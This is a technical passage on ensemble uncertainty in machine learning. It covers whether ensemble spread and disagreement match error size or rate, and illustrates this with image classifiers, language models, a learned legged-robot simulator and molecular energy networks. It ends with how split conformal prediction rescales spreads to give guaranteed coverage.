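Yang and Yee's identity gives a rule for regression. Let g be how much lower the ensemble's mean squared error is than the average member's. By the identity, g equals the mean squared spread, computed with M as the divisor. Let d be the average amount by which the members' learned variances fall short of their squared errors. The ensemble's total predictive variance is too small if d is greater than 2g and too large if d is less than 2g.

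Overconfident members have a large d, which can outweigh the effect of averaging. If the members are calibrated, d is zero and any disagreement makes the total variance too large. In the running example, where g is 0.20, overconfident members that each understate their squared error of 1.5 by 0.40 would give a total variance of exactly the right size.

Without the learned variance, d equals a member's whole squared error, so the spread is too large only if averaging removes more than half of that error. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M when calculating the spread lowers this threshold to 44% for five members. In the song data, averaging removed only about 4%. Noise and errors the members share make a reduction of half hard to reach, so a raw spread is more often too small.

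By the same rule, averaging can't easily explain the acrolein force result. A spread 4.8 times the ensemble's error would mean that averaging had cut the squared error to about 1/24 of a typical member's. Averaging eight networks with independent errors would cut it only to 1/8. Either the networks' errors cancelled unusually well, or the stated force uncertainty includes more than the plain spread of the force magnitudes.

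For classifiers, averaging the members' predictions raises accuracy and, through disagreement, lowers confidence. If the gain in accuracy and the loss of confidence add up to more than the members' overconfidence, the averaged probability of the chosen class is too low on average. A developer can measure all of these quantities, for regression as well as classification, by scoring the members and the ensemble on the same held-out labels.

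## Whether the rate of disagreement between classifiers equals their error rate

Scoring an ensemble on held-out data requires labels, which may be expensive or unavailable. One well-known result suggests that disagreement between classifiers, which can be measured without labels, could estimate their error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks and found that the fraction of test images on which the two disagreed was close to the fraction that each got wrong. If this held generally, raw disagreement would match the error rate without any correction.

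The rate at which two classifiers disagree need not equal their error rate. Two networks that each misclassify 10% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never misclassify the same input.

### Pairs of image classifiers

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that the disagreement rate nearly equals the error rate for networks trained on separate data sets. Jiang and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data disagreed only slightly less, though a much larger drop would be expected. The researchers trained residual networks, a standard design for image recognition, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house-number images. They also tested simpler networks on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. The averages below are for residual networks trained on 10,000 images.

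| What differs between the two networks | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

The last two rows are closest to a deep ensemble, whose members share their training data. When the networks had different starting weights, disagreement understated the error by about 9% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on CIFAR-100, far less than the factor of four or five in the song data. Disagreement also rose and fell with the error when the team changed settings such as network width. The match was worse for simple networks trained on the full set of handwritten digits.

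The disagreement rate of a single pair of networks was often enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. In one comparison, averaging over four pairs reduced the typical relative gap between the two rates from 11% to 3%.

### Why calibration makes the rates equal

Jiang and colleagues explain the match between the disagreement rate and the error rate with a theorem that assumes a form of calibration. Each network that a training recipe could produce casts one vote for its chosen class, however confident it is. The theorem requires that, among all pairs of an input and a class in which the class receives a share q of the votes, the class is correct in a fraction q of cases. This condition is called class-aggregated calibration because it pools the classes, so an excess for "cat" can offset a shortage for "dog" at the same vote share.

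Let N(q) be the average number of classes per input that receive the share q, and let T(q) be the average number that receive this share and are also correct. Calibration means that T(q) = qN(q) for every q. The proof then has three steps:

1. If the correct class has a vote share of q, a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 1 − q. Averaged over inputs, the error rate is the sum of (1 − q)T(q) over all values of q.
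2. Two networks chosen at random disagree if the first votes for some class and the second votes for another. For a class with share q, this has probability q(1 − q). Averaged over inputs, the disagreement rate is the sum of q(1 − q)N(q).
3. Replacing T(q) with qN(q) in the first sum turns it into the second, so the two rates are equal.

The proof holds for any type of model and any source of randomness. It also holds when the test data differ from the training data, as long as the votes are calibrated on the test data.

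Without calibration, subtracting the two sums gives the gap:

$$\text{error}-\text{disagreement}=\sum_q (1-q)\,\big[T(q)-q\,N(q)\big].$$

The gap therefore can't exceed the sum of |T(q) − qN(q)|, which Jiang and colleagues call the class-aggregated calibration error. This limit is loose in practice. For CIFAR-10 networks with different starting weights, it was 9.8 percentage points, while the actual gap was 3.0.

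*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the equality from bias and variance instead. Each vote and each correct label is represented as a list of zeros with a 1 in the position of its class. The squared distance between two such lists is 2 if the classes differ and 0 if they match. A member's expected squared error is therefore twice its error rate, while the variance of the votes, summed over the classes, equals the disagreement rate. Since squared error is variance plus the label's squared distance from the average vote, error equals disagreement exactly when that distance equals the variance on average, as it would if the label were one more member's vote. The same condition in regression was s² + b² = v.

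Calibration is sufficient but not necessary for the disagreement rate to equal the error rate. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which miscalibration at two vote shares cancels out, so both rates are 25%.

### An example with two classes

Suppose 80% of networks call each image in a set "cat" and 20% call it "dog". Two random networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 80% of the images really are cats, a random network is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

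If only 60% are cats, the error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. The disagreement rate stays at 0.32 because its calculation doesn't use the labels.

| Images that are cats | Disagreement | Error of a random network | Error of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 26% | 10% |
| 80% | 32% | 32% | 20% |
| 60% | 32% | 44% | 40% |

In the first row, the votes are underconfident, so disagreement overstates the error rate. The last column matters to anyone who uses the ensemble's combined answer, because even with perfect calibration, disagreement equals the error rate of a single member, and the majority vote is wrong less often.

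Noisy labels make the condition harder to meet. Suppose the best possible answer is right only 70% of the time because the labels are partly random. Networks that had all learned this answer would never disagree but would be wrong 30% of the time. For their votes to be calibrated, 30% of the networks would have to choose the less likely answer, which would raise a typical network's error to 42%. Good classifiers on noisy data should therefore disagree less often than they are wrong. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it doesn't change which class a network chooses.

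### The problem of checking calibration

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a shorter proof and argue that the theorem is less useful than it looks. They point out that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble predicts for itself. The same result holds for a single network if its answers are sampled from its class probabilities. In effect, the theorem is that a model with correct probabilities correctly predicts its own error rate.

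Their main objection is that using the theorem to avoid labels is circular. Checking calibration on new data requires labels for that data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly. Measuring the error takes few labels. With 400 randomly chosen examples, an estimate of a 33% error rate has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, smaller than the gap between error and disagreement in the CIFAR-10 experiment with different starting weights.

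The alternative is to assume that calibration carries over from one data set to another. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, evaluating them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet images of the same classes. They started with the images on which the networks agreed most and gradually included those with more disagreement. Calibration worsened on both test sets as these images were added, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The theorem's limit on the gap is therefore least informative where the networks are most likely to be wrong.

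The same experiment also gave some support to the original finding. The gap between error and disagreement levelled off as harder images were added, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement can evidently track error more closely than the measured calibration would suggest, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

After reading a draft of the critique, Jiang and colleagues accepted the circularity objection and added it to the final version of their paper. They replied that calibration can apparently be assumed when the test data resemble the training data. Their CIFAR-100 results suggest this is only roughly true, since the gap was about 9 percentage points on ordinary test images for networks trained on the same data.

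### Unfamiliar images

The equality can fail badly when the test data differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues tested it on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on one style at a time.

| Training style | Test style | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Art | 26% | 25% |
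| Photographs | Art | 33% | 26% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52% | 29% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67% | 21% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 72% | 25% |

The first and last rows have the same disagreement, but the last has almost three times the error. Without labels, a user who saw 25% disagreement could not tell these cases apart.

Relying on a single pair of networks is also riskier on unfamiliar data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compared 1,000 ImageNet training runs. On the standard validation images, accuracy differed between runs by close to what chance errors would produce, but on shifted test sets some networks were better than others by more than chance would explain.

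A later method, agreement-on-the-line, does not assume that the rates are equal. It measures how often many pairs of networks agree on the original data and on the new data. When these two agreement rates are suitably transformed and plotted against each other, the points often fall on a straight line, and the networks' accuracies often fall on the same line. This line and the networks' accuracy on the labeled original data then give an estimate of their accuracy on the new data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that this works for fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model if each copy starts with a different random final layer. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error of the estimates was 15% with random final layers and 37% when only the data order varied.

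Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested agreement-on-the-line and nine other methods with 1,444 models and 29 shifted data sets. They scored how well each method ranked models by accuracy, a weaker requirement than getting the error rate right. The rank correlation for agreement-on-the-line was above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 data sets. It was 0.98 for microscope images of cells, even though calibration was poor. But it was −0.64 for tissue images from different hospitals and −0.53 for a subgroup of chest X-rays, where the method tended to rank the worse models higher.

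### Language models

For two classifiers that choose between two answers, the disagreement rate is the sum of their error rates minus twice the rate at which both are wrong. It equals their average error rate only if both are wrong at exactly half that average rate. If both are wrong more often than that, the disagreement rate is lower than their average error rate.

Language models can share almost all their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in a benchmark but gave different answers to less than 0.2% of all the questions. This pair is an extreme case, but errors were substantially correlated across many models, and more so for the more accurate ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that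 models that answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Repeated answers from one model can also agree far more often than they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, on graduate-level science questions with four options. On average, 89% of the answers to a question matched the most common one, but that answer was correct only 48% of the time. These averages imply that two random answers to the same question would differ at most about 21% of the time. A random answer would be wrong at least 41% of the time, even if every minority answer were correct. Disagreement was therefore at most about half the error rate.

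Agreement can still indicate which tasks are feasible. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used three recent models to infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models were more accurate where they agreed more (rank correlation 0.98), but a researcher would still need labels to convert a level of agreement into an error rate.

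Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, detect some shared errors without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. If two models both accept both claims, they must both have accepted the false one, so the rate at which this happens is a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since their answers are then consistent. In tests with 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

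### A rate for the data set, not for one input

When the two rates match, they match only as averages over many inputs. In the calibrated example, a random network is wrong with probability 0.2 if the image shows a cat and 0.8 if it shows a dog. Two random networks disagree with probability 0.32 in both cases, so disagreement never equals the error rate for a particular image. Jiang and colleagues report that real test sets contain many inputs where disagreement is higher than the error and many where it is lower, and that these differences largely cancel out.

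Disagreement on a single input can still be a useful warning. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, flag answers as likely mistakes when a second language model assigns them low probability. This use depends only on how the answers rank by that probability.

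## Ranking errors and sizing them

A user who wants to flag the most doubtful predictions only needs to rank them by spread, and the ranking stays the same even if every spread is a tenth of the right size. However, if errors are Gaussian, intervals extending one such spread either side of the prediction would contain only 8% of outcomes instead of 68%.

Choosing examples to label and abstaining on a fixed share of inputs also need only the order of the uncertainties. Intervals and safety margins need their size. For example, a robot that stays three spreads away from a wall must convert the spread to centimetres. A threshold in physical units also needs the size. Garain and colleagues' rule for accepting force predictions rejected almost all of them because the uncertainties were several times too large. A user with labelled examples needs only the order, because they can choose the threshold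 that gives an acceptable error rate.

Even a perfect spread can't rank errors perfectly, because each error is partly random. If Gaussian errors at one input have twice the standard deviation of those at another, the more uncertain input has the larger error in (2/π) arctan 2, or 70%, of cases. With a tenfold difference, the share rises to 94%. The rank correlation between spread and error therefore depends on how much the true uncertainty varies between inputs, as well as on the quality of the spread.

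### The Robotic World Model

The size of the disagreement matters when it is used as a penalty in planning. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) built the robot simulator that Singh tested, a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. They used it to train walking controllers, or policies, for the robot ANYmal D. Policies trained this way tend to exploit the simulator's mistakes. To discourage this, they subtracted the disagreement among five predictors, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. A λ of 1.0 worked. At 0.5 or below, the policies did well in the simulator but collided or failed to walk when tested, and at 2.0 or above, the robot mostly stood still.

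Li and colleagues justified the penalty with a plot in which the disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error", which is a claim about ranking errors. In November 2026, Singh used the released code and trained model to test both whether disagreement ranked the errors correctly and whether it matched their size. The data were ten recorded episodes of walking, totaling 200 seconds at 50 steps per second, which gave 20 non-overlapping trajectories. In each trajectory, the model read 32 true states and then predicted up to 368 more from its own outputs, compared with 100 in policy training.

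Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 up to 100 steps. The error is summed over the 45 numbers that describe the robot's state, so some of the random variation in the individual numbers averages out.

Errors grow along any rollout (a run of the model on its own predictions), so a step counter would also correlate with them. Ensemble disagreement ranked errors better than the counter at every horizon from 8 steps on, but much of its correlation with error came from differences between rollouts. Over 368 steps, the linear correlation was 0.61, and it fell to 0.42 once Singh removed the average differences between rollouts and between steps. Up to 8 or 32 steps, the remaining correlation was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Disagreement is therefore better at identifying which rollouts have large errors than at identifying where in a rollout the large errors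 occur.

Ensemble disagreement was a very poor estimate of error size, and it got worse at longer horizons. Each row of the table pools all steps up to that row's horizon. For each of the ten episodes, Singh fitted the multipliers on the other nine and tested them on that one.

| Steps ahead | Coverage at ±1 spread | Multiplier needed for 68% | Coverage at ±1, one multiplier for all horizons | Coverage at ±1, separate multipliers | Coverage at ±2, separate multipliers |
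|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 6.3 to 6.8 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 86.3% |
| 8 | 10.0% | 10.4 to 12.4 | 50.6% | 68.4% | 85.1% |
| 32 | 7.0% | 16.4 to 18.8 | 37.1% | 68.3% | 84.5% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 28.9 to 31.9 | 26.5% | 68.2% | 83.5% |
| 368 | 3.6% | 40.3 to 43.0 | 21.2% | 68.2% | 83.6% |

### Why the spread was too small

Some of the shortfall in spread is present after a single step, before any error has accumulated. The mean squared error at one step was 174 times what the spread implied (95% interval 82 to 255), so the spread was about 13 times too small. The factor is about 10 when estimated from mean absolute error and 6.6 when estimated from coverage. The three estimates would agree if the errors were Gaussian and the spread were wrong by the same factor everywhere, so their disagreement suggests that a minority of the errors are very large.

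The five predictors are also far from independent. They are small output heads on one recurrent network, and each shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so their predictions can differ only through how each head processes the shared layers' output. To measure the effect of this sharing, Singh trained five separate networks and compared them with ensembles of five heads trained on the same data.

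The evaluation code is another cause. After each step, it averages the five predictions and gives that average to every head as the next input. The spread at step 100 therefore measures how much the heads differ over one step from a common history, while the error has built up over 100 steps. If each head instead continues from its own predictions, the differences can accumulate too. On the released model, this change alone raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

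| Ensemble of five | One step | 100 steps, average fed back | 100 steps, separate rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared layers | 16% | 4.6% | 33% |
| Singh's models, shared layers | 36% | 8.2% | 46% |
| Singh's models, separate networks | 50% | 15.3% | 60% |

All the figures are coverage at ±1 spread. The released model's figures come from the 20 trajectories. The others come from only four trajectories, taken from two episodes kept out of training.

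Singh compares these results with 68%, which is too high a target for so few members, and concludes that even separate networks with separate rollouts leave a gap. Based on the t distribution, five ideal members would have 59% coverage, about the same as the measured 60%. In a larger test on all 20 trajectories, ensembles of three separate networks reached 48%, compared with an ideal of 52%.

On this reading, much of the shortfall at 100 steps came from how the ensemble was built and run. When the average was fed back for 100 steps, the separate networks' spread was 1.65 times as large as that of the shared-layer ensembles, but their error was lower by a factor of 1.23. Separate networks also have 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing layers. Average coverage can be good even when there are errors in both directions. At one step, the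 separate networks' squared error was still 2.6 times what their spread implied.

The usual remedy, adding a learned variance, would not have helped this model. Its loss is the squared error of a random sample from each head's predicted Gaussian. On average that loss equals

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at σ = 0, however noisy the outcome. The heads' learned standard deviations were 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. Li and colleagues read the low values as a sign that the environment has little randomness, but the loss would push them towards zero in any environment. On synthetic data with known noise, Singh found that this loss gave a standard deviation 22 times too small, while the likelihood loss recovered it almost exactly.

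### Rescaling, and the effect on a policy

Multiplying the spread by a separate factor for each horizon restored coverage at one standard deviation, as the table of multipliers shows. Coverage at two standard deviations stayed near 84% instead of 95% because the errors have heavy tails. No record of the released model's training data exists, so it may have trained on these same ten episodes. When models that Singh trained were tested on held-out episodes, pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 individual checks came within ten percentage points of the target. Multipliers fitted to one model also failed on another, changing coverage by up to 67.5 percentage points. The procedure resembles conformal prediction, whose guarantee would require exchangeable episodes.

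A spread that is too small by a constant factor need not harm a penalty, because a larger weight λ can make up for it. A factor that grows with the horizon is harder to correct for, since a weight that suits the one-step error is almost five times too small for the error accumulated by 100 steps. Whether this matters depends on what the penalty is for. Singh reads the theory behind it as requiring a bound on the one-step error at each state the policy visits, and under that reading the growth is not a fault. Singh also did not test the version of the code that generates imagined motion for policy training, which follows one ensemble member per simulated robot instead of feeding back the average.

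The test of the spread trained no policies, but a follow-up did. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) built a physics model of the robot and trained new simulators on 6 million steps from it. The released simulator's heads disagreed by 0.46 on average while a working policy walked inside it, and the new simulators' heads disagreed by 1.08 to 2.04. With the same penalty weight, a policy trained in one of the new simulators learned to end each imagined episode almost immediately, because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. So a weight tuned on one ensemble may not suit another, even if both rank errors well.

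This is weaker evidence than a direct test of calibration would be. Singh found that the new simulators were trained with poor scaling of the state and too few passes over the data. Singh also has not trained a policy with a recalibrated penalty. Both studies also cover a single robot with a single gait on flat ground, and neither used real hardware.

### A weak ranking for molecules

In chemistry, Mehdi and colleagues found a much weaker ranking in May 2026. They trained four copies of AIMNet2, a neural network that predicts the energies of molecules, and tested them on 3.76 million molecules held out of training. The rank correlation between the spread of the four predictions and the error was 0.229. If the two have a Gaussian dependence, the molecule with the larger spread has the larger error in about 58% of random pairs, compared with about 86% for a correlation of 0.90.

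They also used the spread as a classifier, calling a prediction unreliable if its spread was above the median. This was right for 57.6% of molecules, while always answering "reliable" would have been right for 60%. This comparison depends on the choice of threshold. The median rule has to flag 50% of predictions, but only 40% were unreliable by the study's definition, an error above 1.64 kcal/mol. Under that rule, a random ranking would score 50% and a perfect one only 90%.

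The 57.6% accuracy also adds little to the rank correlation, because a correlation of 0.229 implies an accuracy of about 57% at this threshold if the dependence is Gaussian. The same calculation gives about 61% if the rule flags only the 15% of molecules with the largest spreads, which would narrowly beat the baseline. Always answering "reliable" finds no bad predictions, so it doesn't help anyone decide which molecules to recalculate.

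The ensemble spread still ranked errors poorly compared with what was possible. Mehdi and colleagues trained a small classifier, PROBE, to predict reliability from the internal representations of a single AIMNet2 network. It was right 71.6% of the time. The mean error was 0.49 kcal/mol among the 100,000 predictions it rated most reliable and 11.3 kcal/mol among the 100,000 it rated least reliable. The true uncertainty therefore varied greatly between molecules, so chance variation in individual errors can't explain why the spread ranked errors so weakly.

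PROBE had an advantage over the spread because only PROBE was trained on labelled errors. The spread may also have done worse because the team divided it by the square root of the number of atoms, but defined reliability using the undivided energy error of the whole molecule. If larger molecules tend to have larger errors, that division removes information that helps rank the errors.

Mehdi and colleagues also tried choosing molecules to label, a use where only the ranking matters. In each of two rounds, they added a million molecules from a pool of about 20 million to the training set, picking those with the largest spread or those that PROBE rated least reliable. The root-mean-square error fell from 3.03 to 2.82 kcal/mol with the spread and from 3.23 to 2.71 with PROBE. They call this result only suggestive. Each method had a single run, and the spread method retrained four networks while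 PROBE retrained one. No run chose molecules at random, so we can't tell whether choosing by spread was better than random selection.

### What disagreement adds to confidence

A single classifier's confidence already measures uncertainty, so using an ensemble to flag likely errors is worth the extra computation only if disagreement adds information beyond that confidence.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) separated disagreement between ensemble members from the members' own uncertainty in image classifiers. It measured each network's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. With this measure, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance between them. The variance was higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But among images with the same average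 member uncertainty, it was almost the same for both kinds, differing by at most a few percentage points. Most of the extra disagreement on unfamiliar images therefore accompanied higher uncertainty in the individual networks.

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of about the same accuracy. The two models' per-image improvements over a single small network had a correlation of 0.81. They advise caution about treating disagreement as a separate measure of model uncertainty. However, their main test compares familiar images with unfamiliar ones rather than correct predictions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether disagreement helps to find errors.

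Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, addressed that question with simulations. Their example is a team that checks the output of detectors for synthetic video and has time for only 10% of the clips. They fixed the ensemble's labels and changed only the score that orders the queue. One score is the entropy H of the averaged probability, which is highest at 0.5. The other is the disagreement D, which is already one part of that entropy:

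$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+D.$$

Disagreement and entropy can rank the same clips differently. Suppose five members give one clip probabilities of 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55 of being synthetic, and give another 0.70, 0.85, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.97. Disagreement is about 19 times higher for the second clip (0.044 against 0.0023). But the average probabilities are 0.50 and 0.88. If these averages are calibrated, the ensemble's label is wrong half the time for clips like the first and 12% of the time for clips like the second. Entropy is higher for the first clip, so it ranks the two correctly by their chance of error.

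In the simulations, each member's logit was the sum of a signal from the true class, an ambiguity common to all members, and the member's own noise. In 40% of cases, the standard deviation of the members' own noise was up to six times as large as in the rest. The simulations covered 40 combinations of noise ratio and ensemble size (3 to 50 members), with 200 repetitions of each.

Disagreement alone caught fewer errors than entropy in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. The best score combining the members' scatter with their average prediction caught at most 3.7 points more errors than entropy, and the gain was clear only with the largest noise ratio and at most ten members. At that ratio, the gain fell from 3.4 points with three members to 0.8 with 50.

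Bernardino and Aparicio prove a bound that helps to explain the decline. Let s be the standard deviation of the common ambiguity, and let τ₀ and τ₁ be those of the members' own noise in ordinary and noisy cases. For a given average output, knowing which kind of case it is can change the probability of an error by at most

$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2)}{M s^2}.$$

With s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.9, the bound is 22 percentage points for three members and 1.3 for 50. More members make the noisy cases easier to recognise, but averaging also removes more of the noise that made those cases risky. The bound applies to a classifier that averages the members' outputs before converting them to probabilities. The simulated classifier averaged the probabilities instead, so the bound does not prove the simulation results.

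The model also leaves out one way disagreement could be useful, because it gives ordinary and noisy cases the same common ambiguity. If unfamiliar inputs increased the members' shared error as well as their scatter, disagreement would indicate errors that averaging can't remove, and the bound would no longer hold. The study included no trained detector, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

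Neither study applies directly to the robot simulator or to AIMNet2. A regression network that outputs a single number gives no confidence score to compare with disagreement, so the alternatives are other signals that take little compute. For the robot, Singh tried the size of the model's predicted change from one step to the next. In 70 shorter stretches of up to 100 steps, disagreement had a correlation of 0.68 with the error, compared with only 0.40 for the size of the change, so the ensemble did add information here.

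### Testing the ranking in its intended use

Ensemble disagreement can also rank errors less well on the inputs that matter than on the inputs used to test it. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested several uncertainty penalties on learned simulators of two virtual robots, including the largest difference between any two members' predictions. For a running robot, this difference had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the squared error on recordings of other policies. They then trained policies without a penalty and picked those that exploited the simulator's mistakes most. On the states these policies visited, the correlation was 0.58. For a hopping robot it barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.75. The penalty is meant to deal with such policies, so for the running robot the correlation on ordinary recordings overstated how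 well disagreement ranks errors where the penalty is needed.

Even when disagreement correlates strongly with error, it can fail to help with a particular decision. In the follow-up study, Singh corrected the robot simulator by giving it the true state a limited number of times during a rollout. Making these corrections when disagreement was high never beat making them on a fixed schedule, even though disagreement had ranked errors well overall. This is probably because the decision depends on picking out bad moments within a rollout, where the correlation was weaker.

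Ranking predictions by ensemble disagreement needs a separate test for each use, on the kind of inputs expected there and with a score that matches the decision. When the ranking selects predictions for review, the score is the share of all errors caught within the planned number of reviews, compared with the share caught by the best signal that doesn't need an ensemble. When it selects data to label, the score is the accuracy after retraining, compared with the accuracy after adding the same number of random examples.

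## How conformal prediction corrects the spread

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to find how many spreads wide an interval has to be. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, which needs no retraining. With the spread as the scale, it has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples as a calibration set and keep them out of training.
2. For each of these examples, divide the absolute error of the ensemble's mean by the spread. The result is the example's score, so a score of 3 means that the error was three times the spread.
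3. Choose the share α of outcomes that the intervals may miss, such as 0.1 for 90% intervals. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, which is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For every new input, report the interval mean ± q × spread.

The predictions and the order of the spreads stay the same. A single number, q, changes the width of every interval.

### Why the coverage is guaranteed

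Suppose that the calibration examples and a new example are exchangeable. The networks trained on other data, so the same fixed formula turns each example into a score, and the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. The new outcome lies inside its interval exactly when its score is at most q, which happens when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1. Therefore

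$$\Pr(\text{new score}\le q)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding k up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, so the intervals are not needlessly wide on average. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

The proof doesn't assume Gaussian errors, independent members or any relation between the spread and the error. The spread omits noise and shared error, but both still affect q because they are part of the errors on the calibration labels. The guarantee would hold even if the spreads were random numbers, but the intervals would then be wide and narrow in arbitrary places. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee holds for any score, but that the score determines whether the intervals are useful.

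### The five predictions again

With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If q = 6.2, the naive interval of 10.1 ± 0.37 becomes 10.1 ± 1.39, or roughly 8.7 to 11.5, which now contains the true value of 11.0.

q also shows how far the raw spread was from giving a correct 90% interval. A Gaussian 90% interval extends 1.645 times the spread to each side, so a q of 6.2 means the raw intervals needed to be 3.8 times as wide. A q below 1.645 means the raw intervals were too wide, as they were for the acrolein forces.

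Some of that factor of 3.8 comes from having only five members. Even if the outcome behaved exactly like a sixth member, q would have to be 2.34. The remaining factor of about 2.6 could come from noise, shared error or heavy tails, and q alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

### How many calibration examples

The 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new inputs. Any particular calibration set gives a q that is somewhat too small or too large, so coverage stays off target for as long as that q is used. Angelopoulos and Bates show that, if the scores have no ties, this long-run coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 90% intervals, this gives the following ranges of coverage.

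| Calibration examples | Rank of the score used as q | Long-run coverage, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th | 74% to 99% |
| 100 | 91st | 84% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 88% to 92% |

Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 examples enough for most purposes.

The same calculation shows how much to trust a measured q. If the errors divided by the spread were Gaussian, a q from 19 examples would usually lie between 0.68 and 1.5 times its correct value. A measured q of 6.2 would be compatible with a correct value from 4.1 to 9.1. Nineteen examples are therefore enough to show that this spread is far too small, but not to determine by how much. With 1,000 examples, q would usually be within about 6% of its correct value.

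Higher coverage levels need more calibration examples. A 90% interval needs at least 9, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. With fewer, the required rank k is larger than the number of examples n, and only an infinitely wide interval has the coverage guarantee.

Related calibration examples also give a weaker coverage guarantee than the same number of unrelated ones. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* uses ensembles of networks designed for quantum computers to predict whole curves, each at many points. Errors at neighbouring points on a curve tend to be similar, so the paper assumes only that complete curves are exchangeable. In one test, 50 calibration curves with 30 points each gave 1,500 scores. For that test, the paper's theorem guarantees an average coverage of 88.2%, against a target of 90%. Adding curves would bring the guarantee closer to 90%, while adding points to each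 curve would hardly change it. In seven tests without simulated hardware noise, the measured coverage was between 88.4% and 92.1%.

### Spreads close to zero

Five members sometimes agree closely by chance. If the spread is 0.001 and the error is 0.5, the score is 500. A few such scores barely change q, because q depends on their rank and not on their size. But if more than about a tenth of the calibration scores are this large, the q for a 90% interval becomes very large, and so do most of the intervals. Conversely, if all the members agree exactly on a new input, its interval has zero width, whatever q is.

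The quantum ensembles avoid this by adding a small constant ε to every spread, both in the scores and in the intervals. Each interval then extends q × (spread + ε) to each side, which is at least qε. The guarantee still holds if the developer fixes ε without looking at the calibration scores. A larger ε makes the width depend less on disagreement, and a very large ε would give every input almost the same width.

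### A new q for each level

Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a measure like the spread need not scale with the quantiles of the outcome. A developer who has found q for 90% intervals therefore can't use a Gaussian table to convert it to a q for 99% intervals.

If the outcome behaves like a sixth member, the correct q for 90% intervals is 2.34. A 99% Gaussian interval is 1.57 times as wide as a 90% one, and scaling q by that ratio gives 3.66. The correct q for 99% intervals is 5.04, and intervals built with 3.66 would miss 2.9% of outcomes instead of 1%. Singh's multipliers for the robot simulator had the same problem, since they were fitted at one spread and gave too little coverage at two spreads. Repeating step 3 for each level, with the same scores, avoids this error.

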